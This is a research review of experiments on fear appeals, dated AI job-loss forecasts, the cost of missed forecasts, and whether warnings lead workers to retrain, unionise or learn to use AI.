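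Frightening messages work better when they ask for something people need to do only once. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 for one-off actions such as getting vaccinated and 0.21 for repeated ones such as exercising. The effects for messages with and without efficacy statements were also 0.43 and 0.21. The two comparisons may overlap, since one-off actions like vaccination are also the ones with a simple remedy to recommend. The studies weren't randomly assigned to one-off or repeated actions, so the difference could have another cause.

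Making a message more frightening seems to stop helping at some point. In the 21 samples that compared at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did no better than the moderate one (d = −0.05). The confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so extra fear could still help or hurt somewhat. If Janis's theory that too much fear makes people stop listening were right, the most frightening message should have done clearly worse.

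Messages that stressed both how severe the danger was and how likely it was to affect the hearer improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Messages that stressed only its severity improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain (−0.08 to 0.42).

### From attitudes to behaviour

Acting takes more effort than agreeing with a message or planning to act, so fear appeals should change intentions less than attitudes, and behaviour less than intentions. If a warning leads ten more people in a hundred to plan a vaccination and half of them get vaccinated, the vaccination rate rises by only five percentage points.

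In Limbu and Huhmann's review of 54 vaccination studies, messages affected attitudes more often than intentions. Nine of the 13 studies that tested attitudes found a statistically significant effect (69%), compared with 18 of the 38 that tested intentions (47%). With so few studies, chance could easily produce a gap this large. Counting significant results is also a crude method, because a small study can miss a real effect. Many of the studies compared a message about the harm of staying unvaccinated with one about the benefits of vaccination, so it is hard to tell what the frightening message did on its own. Effects on actual vaccination are harder to check, since Limbu and Huhmann list it among the outcomes that researchers have underexplored.

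The large meta-analyses don't show the expected decline in effects from attitudes to intentions to behaviour. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, messages that stressed both severity and personal risk had effects of about 0.2 on attitudes, 0.35 on intentions and 0.4 on behaviour. One explanation is that 170 of the 248 samples measured only one kind of outcome, so these figures mostly compare different experiments. Researchers also tend to measure behaviour that is easy to observe and easy to change, such as signing up for a training session on the spot, and they often rely on people's own reports of what they did. A good test of whether effects shrink would follow the same people from the message to an action that takes money or effort and that someone else can verify.

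Fear may also drive action less than it seems to. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of experiments from 1990 to 2011, discusses Baumeister and colleagues' theory that emotions mainly give people feedback on what they have done. A driver who is frightened while overtaking near a bend learns not to overtake there again. Someone who watches a film about another driver's crash feels the fear without having made a mistake to learn from.

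Two recent experiments found no effect on intentions, but neither changed people's beliefs much. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, about 370 people read either a more or a less threatening article. The more threatening one raised perceived threat by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and intentions were nearly identical in the two groups. The researchers also tried to raise efficacy, but they changed only self-efficacy, not the belief that the measures work, which is the belief that mattered in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis. The articles probably told people little that was new, since the pandemic was already under way.

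Moussaoui and colleagues' Red Cross experiment, in which advice on changing habits didn't raise intentions, had a similar problem. Adding the advice didn't significantly change perceived threat or efficacy either. People who smoke or never exercise have mostly heard the advice before. The team also excluded 45 participants who had spent less than five seconds on pages with text or videos. This sensibly removes people who rush through surveys for the payment, but it would also remove anyone who skipped the material because it was frightening. The team didn't measure avoidance, because it is difficult to measure in an online survey.

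### Would the results carry over to AI warnings?

Most of this evidence comes from health campaigns, which account for 80% of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis. Warnings about AI differ from health campaigns in several ways, most of which probably make the warnings less effective.

| | Typical health message | Typical AI warning | Probable effect on the AI warning |
|---|---|---|---|
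| Recommended action | One clear step, such as a vaccination | Years of retraining, or support for a new law | Weaker |
| Does the action work? | Trials show that it does | Nobody knows which skills will last | Much weaker |
| Who is in danger? | The hearer | Society, and perhaps the hearer | Attitudes may change without behaviour |
| Evidence for the danger | Mostly settled | Experts disagree widely | Weaker, often for good reason |
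| Sender | A health agency | Often a company that sells the technology, or a campaigner | Probably weaker |
| Familiarity of the danger | Known for decades | Fairly new | Stronger at first, less so as warnings pile up |
| Attention | Participants read it because a researcher asks them to | People can scroll past | Weaker |

Among the topics in the meta-analyses, the environment may be the most similar to AI, because the danger is also collective and one person's action does little. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of only 0.06 for environmental messages (11 comparisons), compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for messages about the environment and society (13 samples), but they counted attitudes as well as intentions and behaviour. Frightening messages about collective dangers may therefore change people's opinions but have little effect on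 what they plan to do.

There is little evidence on how the sender changes the effect of a fear appeal. Tannenbaum and colleagues expected warnings from benevolent groups to work better than warnings from self-interested ones, but too few studies described the sender to test this. A few experiments in their data varied how credible the source was. In Fukada's 1975 experiment on syphilis testing, the frightening message had effects of 0.58 and 0.89 when the source was credible, and −0.19 and 0.31 when it wasn't. Umeh (2012) found a smaller difference in the same direction. De Hoog and colleagues (2008) found a slightly larger effect for the less credible source, but with only 30 people in each comparison. Amodei is hard to classify because, as the head of an AI company, he is an expert on the technology and also has a product to sell.

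Novelty is the main reason to expect AI warnings to work better than health messages. When Smart and Fejer (1974) gave people frightening messages about drugs, the effect was close to zero for marijuana, among both users and non-users, but 1.66 for a drug the researchers had invented. People who know nothing about a danger have no opinion to defend. This advantage would have been much greater for AI warnings in 2022 than it is in 2026, when most Americans already say they are worried.

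The effect of fear appeals also varies with the participants. Of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples, 145 were of university students. The average effect was 0.34 for students and 0.14 for samples from the general population, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Country may also make a difference. In Limbu and Huhmann's review, fear appeals significantly raised vaccination intentions in 87.5% of the Chinese studies that tested them, compared with a third of the American ones.

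A reasonable guess is that an AI warning without convincing advice would change American adults' intentions by between 0 and 0.2 standard deviations, and their attitudes by somewhat more. An experiment needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. A smaller study that finds no change in intentions is therefore only weak evidence that the warning had no effect on them.

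## Does a nearer date frighten people more, and what happens when the date passes?

People who warn about AI can often choose which date to lead with. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance that AI will do most jobs by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045 can honestly put either year in a headline, and one who wants people to prepare will be tempted to choose 2030. Under Witte's model, a nearer date should make people feel more at risk, because job losses in 2030 would affect people now in mid-career, most of whom would have retired by 2060. But a nearer date may also be harder to believe, and it will pass sooner.

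### An experiment with three dates

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested three AI timelines on 2,440 American adults. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the abstract of their *Journal of Politics* article, and its press release *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the design more fully.

Three randomly chosen groups read a short text in which experts predicted that "transformative AI" could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted arrival year was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group read no timeline. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how confident they were, and rated their worry about job loss. They also gave their views on policies including limits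 on automation, public money for retraining, and a universal basic income (a regular payment to every citizen, working or not).

Shorter timelines generally didn't increase worry about job loss or support for any of the policies, and they changed people's estimates of when the losses would come only slightly, if at all. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three timeline groups, participants in them were more worried about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of the policies.

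One line in the press release contradicts this, stating that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. That pattern doesn't appear in the abstract or in the detailed results further down the release, where only the 2060 text significantly raised worry on its own. The results therefore seem to show that a warning raised worry a little and that bringing its date forward didn't raise it further.

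The data are too limited to conclude that distant dates frighten people more than near ones. With about 610 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If all three texts raised worry by 0.1 standard deviations, each comparison with the control group would have about a 40% chance of reaching statistical significance, so one significant result out of three would not be surprising. Pooling the three groups makes the comparison more sensitive, which could explain why the overall rise in worry was significant when most of the individual ones weren't.

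For the same reason, the experiment can't rule out a small effect of the date. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had an average effect of only 0.14 in general-population samples, and the difference in effect between two versions of a warning should usually be smaller than that between a warning and no warning. Menon and Zhang can, however, rule out the large effect that many campaigners seem to count on when they stress how little time is left.

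### Psychological distance

Menon and Zhang had a theoretical reason to expect nearer dates to have a larger effect. Construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, holds that people think about distant things in abstract terms and close things in concrete ones. Someone planning a holiday for next year thinks about sunshine and rest, but the day before leaving they think about the passport and the taxi. Psychological distance, or how far removed from oneself something feels, has four dimensions: time, space, social connection and likelihood. On this theory, "AI will transform work in 2060" should call up a vague future society, while "in 2026" should bring to mind a particular employer and next year's rent. These more concrete dangers might then worry people more and make them readier to support a remedy.

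The four dimensions can work against each other, however. Moving the date from 2060 to 2026 brings the danger closer in time, but if the earlier date sounds far-fetched, it pushes the danger further away in likelihood. Nor does the date do much about social distance. *Substance or Spectacle?*, an analysis of Pew Research Center data, found that nearly three in four workers were concerned about what AI would do to workers generally and only one in three about what it would do to them. A worker who thinks of job loss as something that happens to other people can accept a date of 2026 and still expect it to happen to other people, only sooner. (Heavy users of AI were more likely to turn the general concern into a personal one, which suggests that experience may do what a date can't.)

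*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger attempt to make distant risks feel close, using an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life in which such a risk has come true. In one experiment, 1,007 Americans either co-wrote a story with the system about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants, read an expert's story on the value of science funding, or used the system to write about something unrelated. A second experiment, with 894 people, did the same for a cyberattack on satellites. Co-writing the story took about six minutes and made the risk feel closer in both experiments, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations compared with the expert's story and by 0.80 and 0.90 compared with unrelated writing.

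Policy views changed on satellites but barely on science funding. For satellites, support for protective measures rose by 0.54 compared with the expert's story and 0.67 compared with unrelated writing. For science funding, the figures were 0.16 and 0.10, and the 0.10 could be due to chance. People who said they knew little about science funding changed their views somewhat (0.32 and 0.21), while those who knew more hardly changed theirs, even though the risk now felt closer to them too. The satellite experiment also used different and more detailed policy questions, so part of the contrast may come from measurement. Still, AI and jobs probably resemble science funding more than satellite security, because nearly everyone has heard about the subject and many have taken a side.

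Ashkinaze and colleagues note that earlier attempts to reduce psychological distance had inconsistent effects on attitudes and behaviour, and Menon and Zhang place their own result in the same literature. Comparisons between present and future dangers also can't settle whether a nearer date frightens people more. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes an experiment with over 10,000 people that compared future catastrophes with present harms such as bias, disinformation and job loss, so both the kind of danger and its date changed.

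### Why the date made so little difference

The simplest explanation is that people didn't believe the near dates. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than imminent disruption. This is a guess, because they didn't measure how credible people found the forecasts. But a 40-year-old in 2024 would be 76 in 2060, so most people who believed that date should also have noticed that it posed no threat to their own careers.

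One plausible reason near dates sound absurd is that people underestimate exponential growth. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists this tendency among the barriers to public concern about AI, along with the lack of any personal reference point for the danger. Suppose the longest task an AI can do reliably would take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. After two years it is 16 hours. Someone who expects it to grow by one hour every six months will predict five, and a forecast that depends on the 16 will sound like hype to them.

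Polls in which the public predicts advanced AI soon may be weak evidence against the idea that people disbelieve near dates. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 US survey in which adults expected the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence within five. Many AI researchers would call those dates aggressive. But *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* explains that the survey didn't define these terms, and the answers reflect that. Experts often use "AGI" and "human-level AI" for roughly the same thing, yet respondents put them three years apart, and they expected superintelligence no later than human-level AI. The survey's question about sentient AI, which had the same format, allowed "already" and "never" as answers, but the median included only people who gave a number. This also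 makes the timeline look shorter than the public as a whole expects.

A survey that described the developments in plain words found much more scepticism about most of them. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked a random sample of Swedish adults between June and October 2024 whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when.

| Development | Within 5 years | In 6–10 years | Later | Never |
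|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 22% | 35% | 25% | 17% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 13% | 15% | 11% | 61% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 9% | 19% | 13% | 59% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 7% | 14% | 20% | 60% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 3% | 6% | 25% | 66% |
| AI doing all types of jobs as well as humans | 5% | 8% | 15% | 72% |

*Percentages of the roughly 940 people who answered each question, as Fors Connolly and colleagues report them, with some time periods combined.*

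Only 9% expected a major rise in unemployment within five years, and most thought it would never happen. More people expected a superintelligence beyond human control (34%) than expected AI to match humans at every job (28%), so at least some respondents expected the first without expecting the second. That is a possible view, but it may also mean that people hadn't thought about the questions before. Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and they may have been more interested in AI than average.

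Wording also affects experts' forecasts. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation only by 2116, 69 years later, though the two questions are close to equivalent. So an American who expects AGI in two years and a Swede who never expects AI to do every job may not disagree much about what will happen. Menon and Zhang's text was about job loss, and most of the Swedes expected AI never to cause a major rise in unemployment. Anthropic's August 2026 survey suggests that Americans have similar doubts, since far fewer expected AI to do most of their own work by 2030 than expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery.

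A different explanation is that people had already made up their minds. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about the risks of automation "stubborn". In an earlier paper, which Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) summarises, Zhang found in three experiments that raising awareness of automation didn't change policy preferences. But beliefs about automation can change. Scientific information about its likely effects on work reduced people's concerns in a study in the US and Germany (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024). Most participants already saw automation as a major threat to employment, so they had more room to become calmer than more alarmed. Perhaps the same was true of Menon and Zhang's participants.

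Arntz and colleagues also found that the information changed people's demand for policies in opposite directions, depending on their prior beliefs. An average effect of zero therefore doesn't show that a warning had no effect. If a warning raises support for retraining by five points among half the population and lowers it by five among the rest, the average effect is zero even though the warning affected everyone.

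The treatment was also only one short text. People who hear about 2027 repeatedly from executives, relatives and podcasts might react differently. The As-If Machine experiments suggest that a more involving message would make the danger feel closer without necessarily changing views on a familiar subject.

Menon and Zhang did their fieldwork before the advances of 2025 and 2026. Americans have better reason to take a predicted date of 2029 seriously today than they had to take 2026 seriously in March 2024. Fear of losing one's job to AI has also risen since then, at least in Mercer's survey of employees. But after two years of much louder warnings, the typical American's beliefs in August 2026 still implied only about 5% unemployment in 2030, which is a reason to doubt that a new experiment would find a big effect.

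### The same forecast, broken into pieces

How a forecast is presented may matter more than its date. In *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran seven experiments in China on a fictional prediction that AI would replace 58% of human jobs by 2033. They kept the year and the total share of jobs almost constant and varied the explanation that followed.

In the first experiment, 322 people saw one of three versions. One repeated the 58%. Another listed the industries that would lose jobs: logistics, manufacturing, education and the arts, office administration, sales, finance and others. The last listed the same industries with a figure for each, such as 8% for logistics and 7% for manufacturing, adding up to 58%. People who saw the figures for each industry thought mass unemployment from AI was less likely, and felt less threatened by AI, than people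 who saw either of the other versions. Those two versions had about the same effect.

Wu's team calls the version with figures a probability frame, which is misleading because everybody read a flat prediction that AI will take jobs, not that it may. Some simply read the prediction split into parts. Their explanation is that people add up a list of industries as if each were further evidence, but average a list of small percentages, so seven figures below 11% seem minor.

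To test whether the small figures alone were responsible, the researchers cut the list to two entries, services (28%) and everything else (30%). People still felt less threatened with the figures than without them (4.24 against 4.71 on a seven-point scale, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations). The gap was similar when the version with figures predicted slightly more total job loss, 59% instead of 58%. In the fifth experiment, the figures calmed only people who are comfortable with ambiguity. In the last two, people who saw figures were also more supportive of AI research and more willing to recommend jobs that involve working with AI, though these are stated attitudes and intentions.

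The effect is consistent, but confusion may partly explain it. In the English translation, "28% of replaced positions will come from the service industry" describes a share of the lost jobs, and such shares should add up to 100%. A reader who noticed that they came to 58% could reasonably have trusted the forecast less. Wu and colleagues also had no group that read no forecast, so they can say which version is scarier but not whether any of them increased fear.

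If the result holds elsewhere, a single total such as Amodei's "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" is about the most frightening way to present a forecast. A breakdown by occupation would be more useful to someone deciding whether to retrain, and would probably worry them less.

### What a missed date costs

When a predicted AI date passes without incident, people may take later warnings less seriously, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The best tests of this effect come from weather forecasting. In the US, about three-quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared casualties in places with different false alarm rates. They estimated that where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado would kill between 12% and 29% more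 people and injure between 14% and 32% more. Because the study measured casualties instead of relying on what people say, it offers evidence that false alarms can lead to deaths.

Surveys give a more mixed picture. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, found that people who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that those with less trust were less inclined to respond to a warning. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a survey of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern US by Jungkyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, found that a county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether people took shelter. Residents also overestimated the warnings' accuracy. The casualty data deserve more weight because people may misremember or exaggerate how well they responded. However, places with many false alarms could differ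 from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter didn't capture.

AI warnings are a harder case than tornado warnings in most respects. Taking shelter uses up half an hour, while someone who retrains because they wrongly expected AI to take their job could lose years, and people will probably resent that mistake more. People also learn within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, and the same agency issues the next one. Predicted dates for AI take years to arrive, and by then many people will have forgotten who gave them. That protects individual warners, but it may hurt the accurate ones, since people who remember only that "they said AI would take our jobs by now" will discount everybody's warnings.

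People have already debated the use of deadlines in climate campaigning. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Campaigners and journalists turned this into "twelve years to save the planet". Shinichiro Asayama, Rob Bellamy and colleagues criticised this kind of rhetoric in *Why Setting a Climate Deadline Is Dangerous* (2019) and called on the panel to openly challenge the deadline's credibility.

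The main trouble with such a deadline is that climate damage has no sudden threshold in 2030. Each fraction of a degree makes things worse, so cutting emissions in 2031 is still worth doing, but someone who believed in the deadline might conclude otherwise. When the year passes and the world hasn't ended, others will conclude that the scientists lied. Defenders of deadlines can reply that people put things off without a date, and that governments do seem to organise themselves around target years. But people choose a target year for a policy, so it can't be proved wrong the way a predicted year of catastrophe can.

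Job loss from AI, like climate change, would probably build up over years, so a worker who hasn't prepared by 2027 can still prepare in 2028. An AI catastrophe might be different, because if a system escaped human control, there might be no useful action left to take. That deadline would be real, but nobody knows its date. A successful warning would also look like a false alarm. If new laws prevented a catastrophe in 2029, the public would see only that the year had passed without one. Campaigners can't avoid this, but they can explain it in advance.

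*AI 2027* shows how an audience can hold a date against a forecaster before it arrives. In December 2025 the team published a new forecasting model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier one. In January 2026 the *Guardian* presented this as an expert delaying the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Forecasters should revise their forecasts in response to evidence, and the team had said all along that they were uncertain, but any later date looks like a retreat when the title names a year.

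Forecasters have also badly underestimated AI progress, and they seem to lose less trust for it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, people with strong records of prediction gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, and their mathematics kept improving quickly through 2026. AI researchers' even-odds date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 in one survey to 2047 in a similar survey a year later. People who believed the 2060 figure would have had no reason to hurry. In Ripberger's work on tornadoes, missed events and false alarms both damaged trust. But a missed tornado leaves wreckage that makes people ask why there was no siren, while hardly anyone asks why the date in a survey of AI researchers was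 13 years out.

### A failed forecast and an unlucky one

Some of these "missed" dates weren't failed predictions. If AI doesn't take half of office jobs by 2026, a flat prediction that it would is wrong, but a forecast of a 20% chance isn't, because the forecaster thought it probably wouldn't happen.

The title of *AI 2027* referred to the team's modal year, the single year they considered most likely. An event can still be unlikely to happen in its modal year. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI an 8% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% during 2027, 15% during 2028, 12% during 2029, and the rest later or never. Their modal year is 2027 and their median falls in 2029. They also give a 72% chance that 2027 will end without superhuman AI, so they would have no reason to be embarrassed if it did.

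Evidence can still count for or against a forecast given as a probability. Suppose a bold forecaster gave an 80% chance that AI would do most office work by the end of some year, a cautious one gave 20%, and a reader trusted them equally. If it hasn't happened when the year ends, the reader should put the odds at four to one that the cautious forecaster had the better model, because that forecaster gave this outcome an 80% chance and the bold one gave it 20%. The bold forecaster should lose much of their credibility, but not all of it. Over many forecasts, a reader can check whether things to which someone gives 20% happen about a fifth of the time. Transformative AI would arrive only once, so forecasters can build up that kind of record only from smaller forecasts along the way.

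Audiences may not make this distinction, partly because probabilities often drop out before a forecast reaches them. The 2023 survey of AI researchers put the chance of machines outperforming humans at every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A headline could accurately cite either year, and most readers would see only one. Amodei's 2025 forecast was about what AI *could* do within one to five years. Unemployment was still close to 4% in May 2026, after the first year, but the five years don't end until 2030, and "could" allows for nothing happening at all. A listener may well hear "will" and "next year", so when the forecaster later points to the wording, it sounds like an excuse. Sometimes it is one, since saying "could" lets a forecaster get the attention a prediction attracts without the risk of being wrong.

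People can make better decisions when a forecast includes a probability. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), had participants decide, over a series of simulated nights, whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of a system that sometimes gave false alarms. Adding the probability of freezing made people follow the advice more and decide better, while slightly lowering the rate of false alarms did neither. Participants saw the outcome each time, which people hearing about AI don't, so the benefit may be smaller for AI timelines. Still, the study is a reason to think that "a one-in-five chance by 2030" would remain more credible than "by 2030" if nothing happened by then.

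In March 2024, about 600 people in Menon and Zhang's study read that AI would start taking jobs like theirs in 2026. If the researchers could reach the participants again in 2027 and show them all a new warning, they could test the effect of a missed date by checking whether the 2026 group trusts the warning less than the people who had read 2060.

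## Do warnings of job loss lead workers and employers to prepare?

Workers who think AI may take their jobs can train, look for safer work, learn to use AI, save money or join a union. Employers can retrain staff, buy AI tools or change how many people they hire. Menon and Zhang measured worry and policy views, which are weak evidence of whether people take any of these steps. Other researchers have warned people about job loss and then asked what they intended to do. In two of these experiments, the researchers also measured something people did, and the warning made no difference to it in either one.

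### Training for a threatened job

Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, surveyed 3,012 employed Germans in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT came out. Participants named their occupation and guessed what share of its core tasks machines could already do. A randomly chosen group then saw an expert estimate of that share from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The estimate was a much milder message than Amodei's, with no date, no forecast of job losses and no advice.

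About two-thirds of people had guessed lower than the expert estimate of how much of their job machines could do, and people in the most automatable occupations underestimated it the most. In occupations where machines could do at least half of the core tasks, the median guess was 30% and the median expert estimate was 75%. After seeing the estimate, workers in these occupations thought machines could do 12.9 percentage points more of their own job, and their concern about their working future rose by 0.16 standard deviations.

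Workers in highly automatable occupations who saw the estimate also said they were more likely to prepare. The researchers asked how likely people were, from 0 to 100%, to take at least 120 hours of further training within two years, and how likely they were to retrain for a different occupation. In these occupations, workers who hadn't seen the estimate gave an average of 37.6% for further training and 25.6% for retraining. Seeing it raised these averages by 4.6 and 5.2 percentage points. It made little difference in the less automatable occupations.

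These are only intentions, and they are probably inflated. A 120-hour course takes three working weeks, while the average course inside a German company lasts 29 hours, and 37% of the participants had never taken any further training. It is hard to know how much of the extra 4.6 points would remain once people had to schedule and pay for a course. At the end of the survey, the researchers offered everyone information about courses, funding and providers. Only 38.6% accepted, and people who had seen the estimate were no more likely to accept than those who hadn't. Accepting took a click, so it is a weak test of behaviour, but someone who had just decided to retrain would have had a good reason to accept.

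The estimate may also have led people to consider retraining for the wrong occupations. When asked which occupation they would retrain for, people who had seen it didn't choose ones that were any harder to automate. Lergetporer and colleagues suggest that these people knew the figure for their own occupation but not for the alternatives. A bank clerk, for example, might decide to become a bookkeeper without knowing that bookkeeping is also easy to automate.

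Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg calmed people about automation with scientific evidence that it had caused no net loss of jobs. According to Lergetporer and colleagues, this message didn't change what people said they would do in the labour market, so calming people doesn't seem to make them less ready to prepare on average. Arntz and colleagues did find effects on behaviour, but these varied with people's prior beliefs, sometimes in opposite directions.

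### Turning to unions and the government

Americans responded differently. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) surveyed 4,284 US workers and jobseekers aged 24 to 54 in March and April 2022, so this experiment also predates ChatGPT. Participants first estimated their chance of losing their job, or failing to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average estimate was 35%.

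Half of them then saw a figure for the risk in their occupation, beside their own estimate. The figure was the average answer workers in similar jobs had given to the same question in 2020, so it measured other people's fears and wasn't really a forecast. Some participants read that it came from expert economists at Oxford, who had analysed the 2020 survey, and others that it came from people like them. For about 55% the figure was higher than their own estimate, which made it bad news, and for nearly all the others it was good news.

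In the control group, the most frightened workers scored about one standard deviation higher than the least frightened on an index of intentions to retrain, change occupation or join a union. But when Golin and Rauh randomly varied the information people received, the index didn't move. They estimate that a figure 100 points above a person's own guess changes the index by −0.003 standard deviations (standard error 0.089). Intentions to retrain or change occupation didn't respond to either good or bad news. Perhaps the correlation exists because people who plan to retrain also tend to worry, or because people who already wanted to leave their job take a gloomier view of its future.

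Bad news did make people want more help from others. Those whose figure was at least 50 points above their own guess put their chance of joining or staying in a union 9.3 points higher, and they wanted an average income tax rate about four points higher. Their preferred basic income rose by 77 log points, roughly a doubling. However, Golin and Rauh took the logarithm of the amount plus one, so anyone who moved from zero to a positive amount had a very large influence on that result.

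Support for public spending on adult training and on income for the poor rose by 0.29 standard deviations after very bad news and fell by 0.25 after very good news. Some Americans seem to have wanted the government to pay for retraining, although their own intention to retrain had not increased.

Their politics changed less clearly. People who received very bad news placed themselves about 0.2 standard deviations further to the left and were ten points more likely to call inequality a problem. Golin and Rauh's index of populist attitudes, which includes distrust of experts and elites, didn't change significantly, and support for either party showed no clear pattern. The share who said they wouldn't vote at the next election rose by 5.1 points for every 100 points of bad news, but the effects were unclear when Golin and Rauh grouped people by how much bad news they received. Attributing the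 figure to experts or to people like the participant made no clear difference. All of these outcomes are attitudes or intentions, and the largest effects come from the relatively few people whose guesses were furthest from the figure they saw.

Menon and Zhang's timelines, by contrast, did not change participants' policy views. The most likely reason is that their text was about workers in general, while Golin and Rauh's figure was about the participant's own occupation. Golin and Rauh cite a study by Ladreit (2022) in which information about the whole economy changed people's beliefs about jobs in general, but not their beliefs about their own jobs or their policy preferences.

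It is harder to explain why bad news made Germans more willing to train but not Americans. The American sample was large enough that, for someone whose figure was 45 points above their guess, Golin and Rauh's estimates roughly rule out a rise in the index of more than 0.1 standard deviations. One possible reason is that Germans read about tasks, while Americans read about losing their jobs. Workers who learn that machines can do 75% of their tasks may expect the job to change and see training as useful, while workers who read that they have a 75% chance of losing the job may see no point in getting better at it.

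In Lergetporer and colleagues' control group, the more tasks people thought machines could do, the more likely they said they were to take further training, up to about 50% of tasks. Beyond that, the likelihood fell, while their stated likelihood of retraining for a different occupation kept rising. Cost may also affect whether people train. Since 2020, the German employment agency has been able to pay up to the full cost of long courses under a law meant for workers whose jobs technology could replace.

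### Learning to use AI

Some workers may respond to the threat of AI by learning to use it. *Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with full-time workers in the US and Japan. Before reading anything, workers in both countries expected generative AI, which produces text and images, to replace about 10% of jobs within a year and 20% within five. The researchers then randomly assigned them to read an expert estimate that it would replace either 14% or 47% of current jobs.

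Both nationalities moved their forecasts towards the expert figure they had read. In Japan, people who came to expect more job losses also became more willing to use AI at work. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, reports that each extra point of expected job replacement within a year raised this intention by 4.9 points. But people barely changed their one-year forecasts, moving them by about 0.03 points for each point of difference between their forecast and the expert figure. Someone who expected 10% and read 47% would raise their forecast by about 1.1 points (37 × 0.03) and their intention to use AI by about 5.4 points (1.1 × 4.9).

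In the US, people became no more interested in learning about AI or using it at work. They became more pessimistic, especially those with degrees, for whom each extra point of expected job replacement lowered expectations of labour demand by 8.3 points. Indeed Hiring Lab's explanation is that the Japanese had more catching up to do, since 31% of them already used generative AI privately, compared with 69% of the Americans. If so, many of the Americans had already taken the precaution of learning to use AI and still felt threatened.

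### What workers fear and what has happened

Using AI may make people more afraid of losing their jobs. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 25,146 people in the US in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The average was 25% among those who used it at work and 18% among those who didn't. Among users, ten extra hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even among people of similar age and education in the same broad group of occupations.

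The less frightened half were also more likely to use AI for writing (48.5%, compared with 33.9% of the more frightened half), while the more frightened half were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and designing technology. Hartley and colleagues think people see AI as a helper when it drafts their emails and as a replacement when they watch it do the core of their job. This is a correlation, and perhaps frightened workers use AI more because they are trying to keep up.

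The 20% average overstates the typical worker's fear. About half of the workers put their chance of losing their job to AI below 5%, and a smaller number with very high estimates pulled the average up. This fits the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, in which 10% of workers in 2025 were concerned about losing their own job to AI, while 60% expected layoffs or fewer workers in their industry.

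To compare these fears with labour-market data, Hartley and colleagues checked whether, after ChatGPT's release, job adverts fell more or moves from work into unemployment rose more in occupations that were more exposed to AI. Neither change was statistically significant. Where predicted AI use was ten points higher, adverts fell by an estimated 2.7% relative to other occupations, with a standard error of 2.7. When they measured exposure with Anthropic's data on how people use AI, they found a statistically significant fall of 11%. They distrust that result because employers may push AI hardest in occupations where they are already cutting costs.

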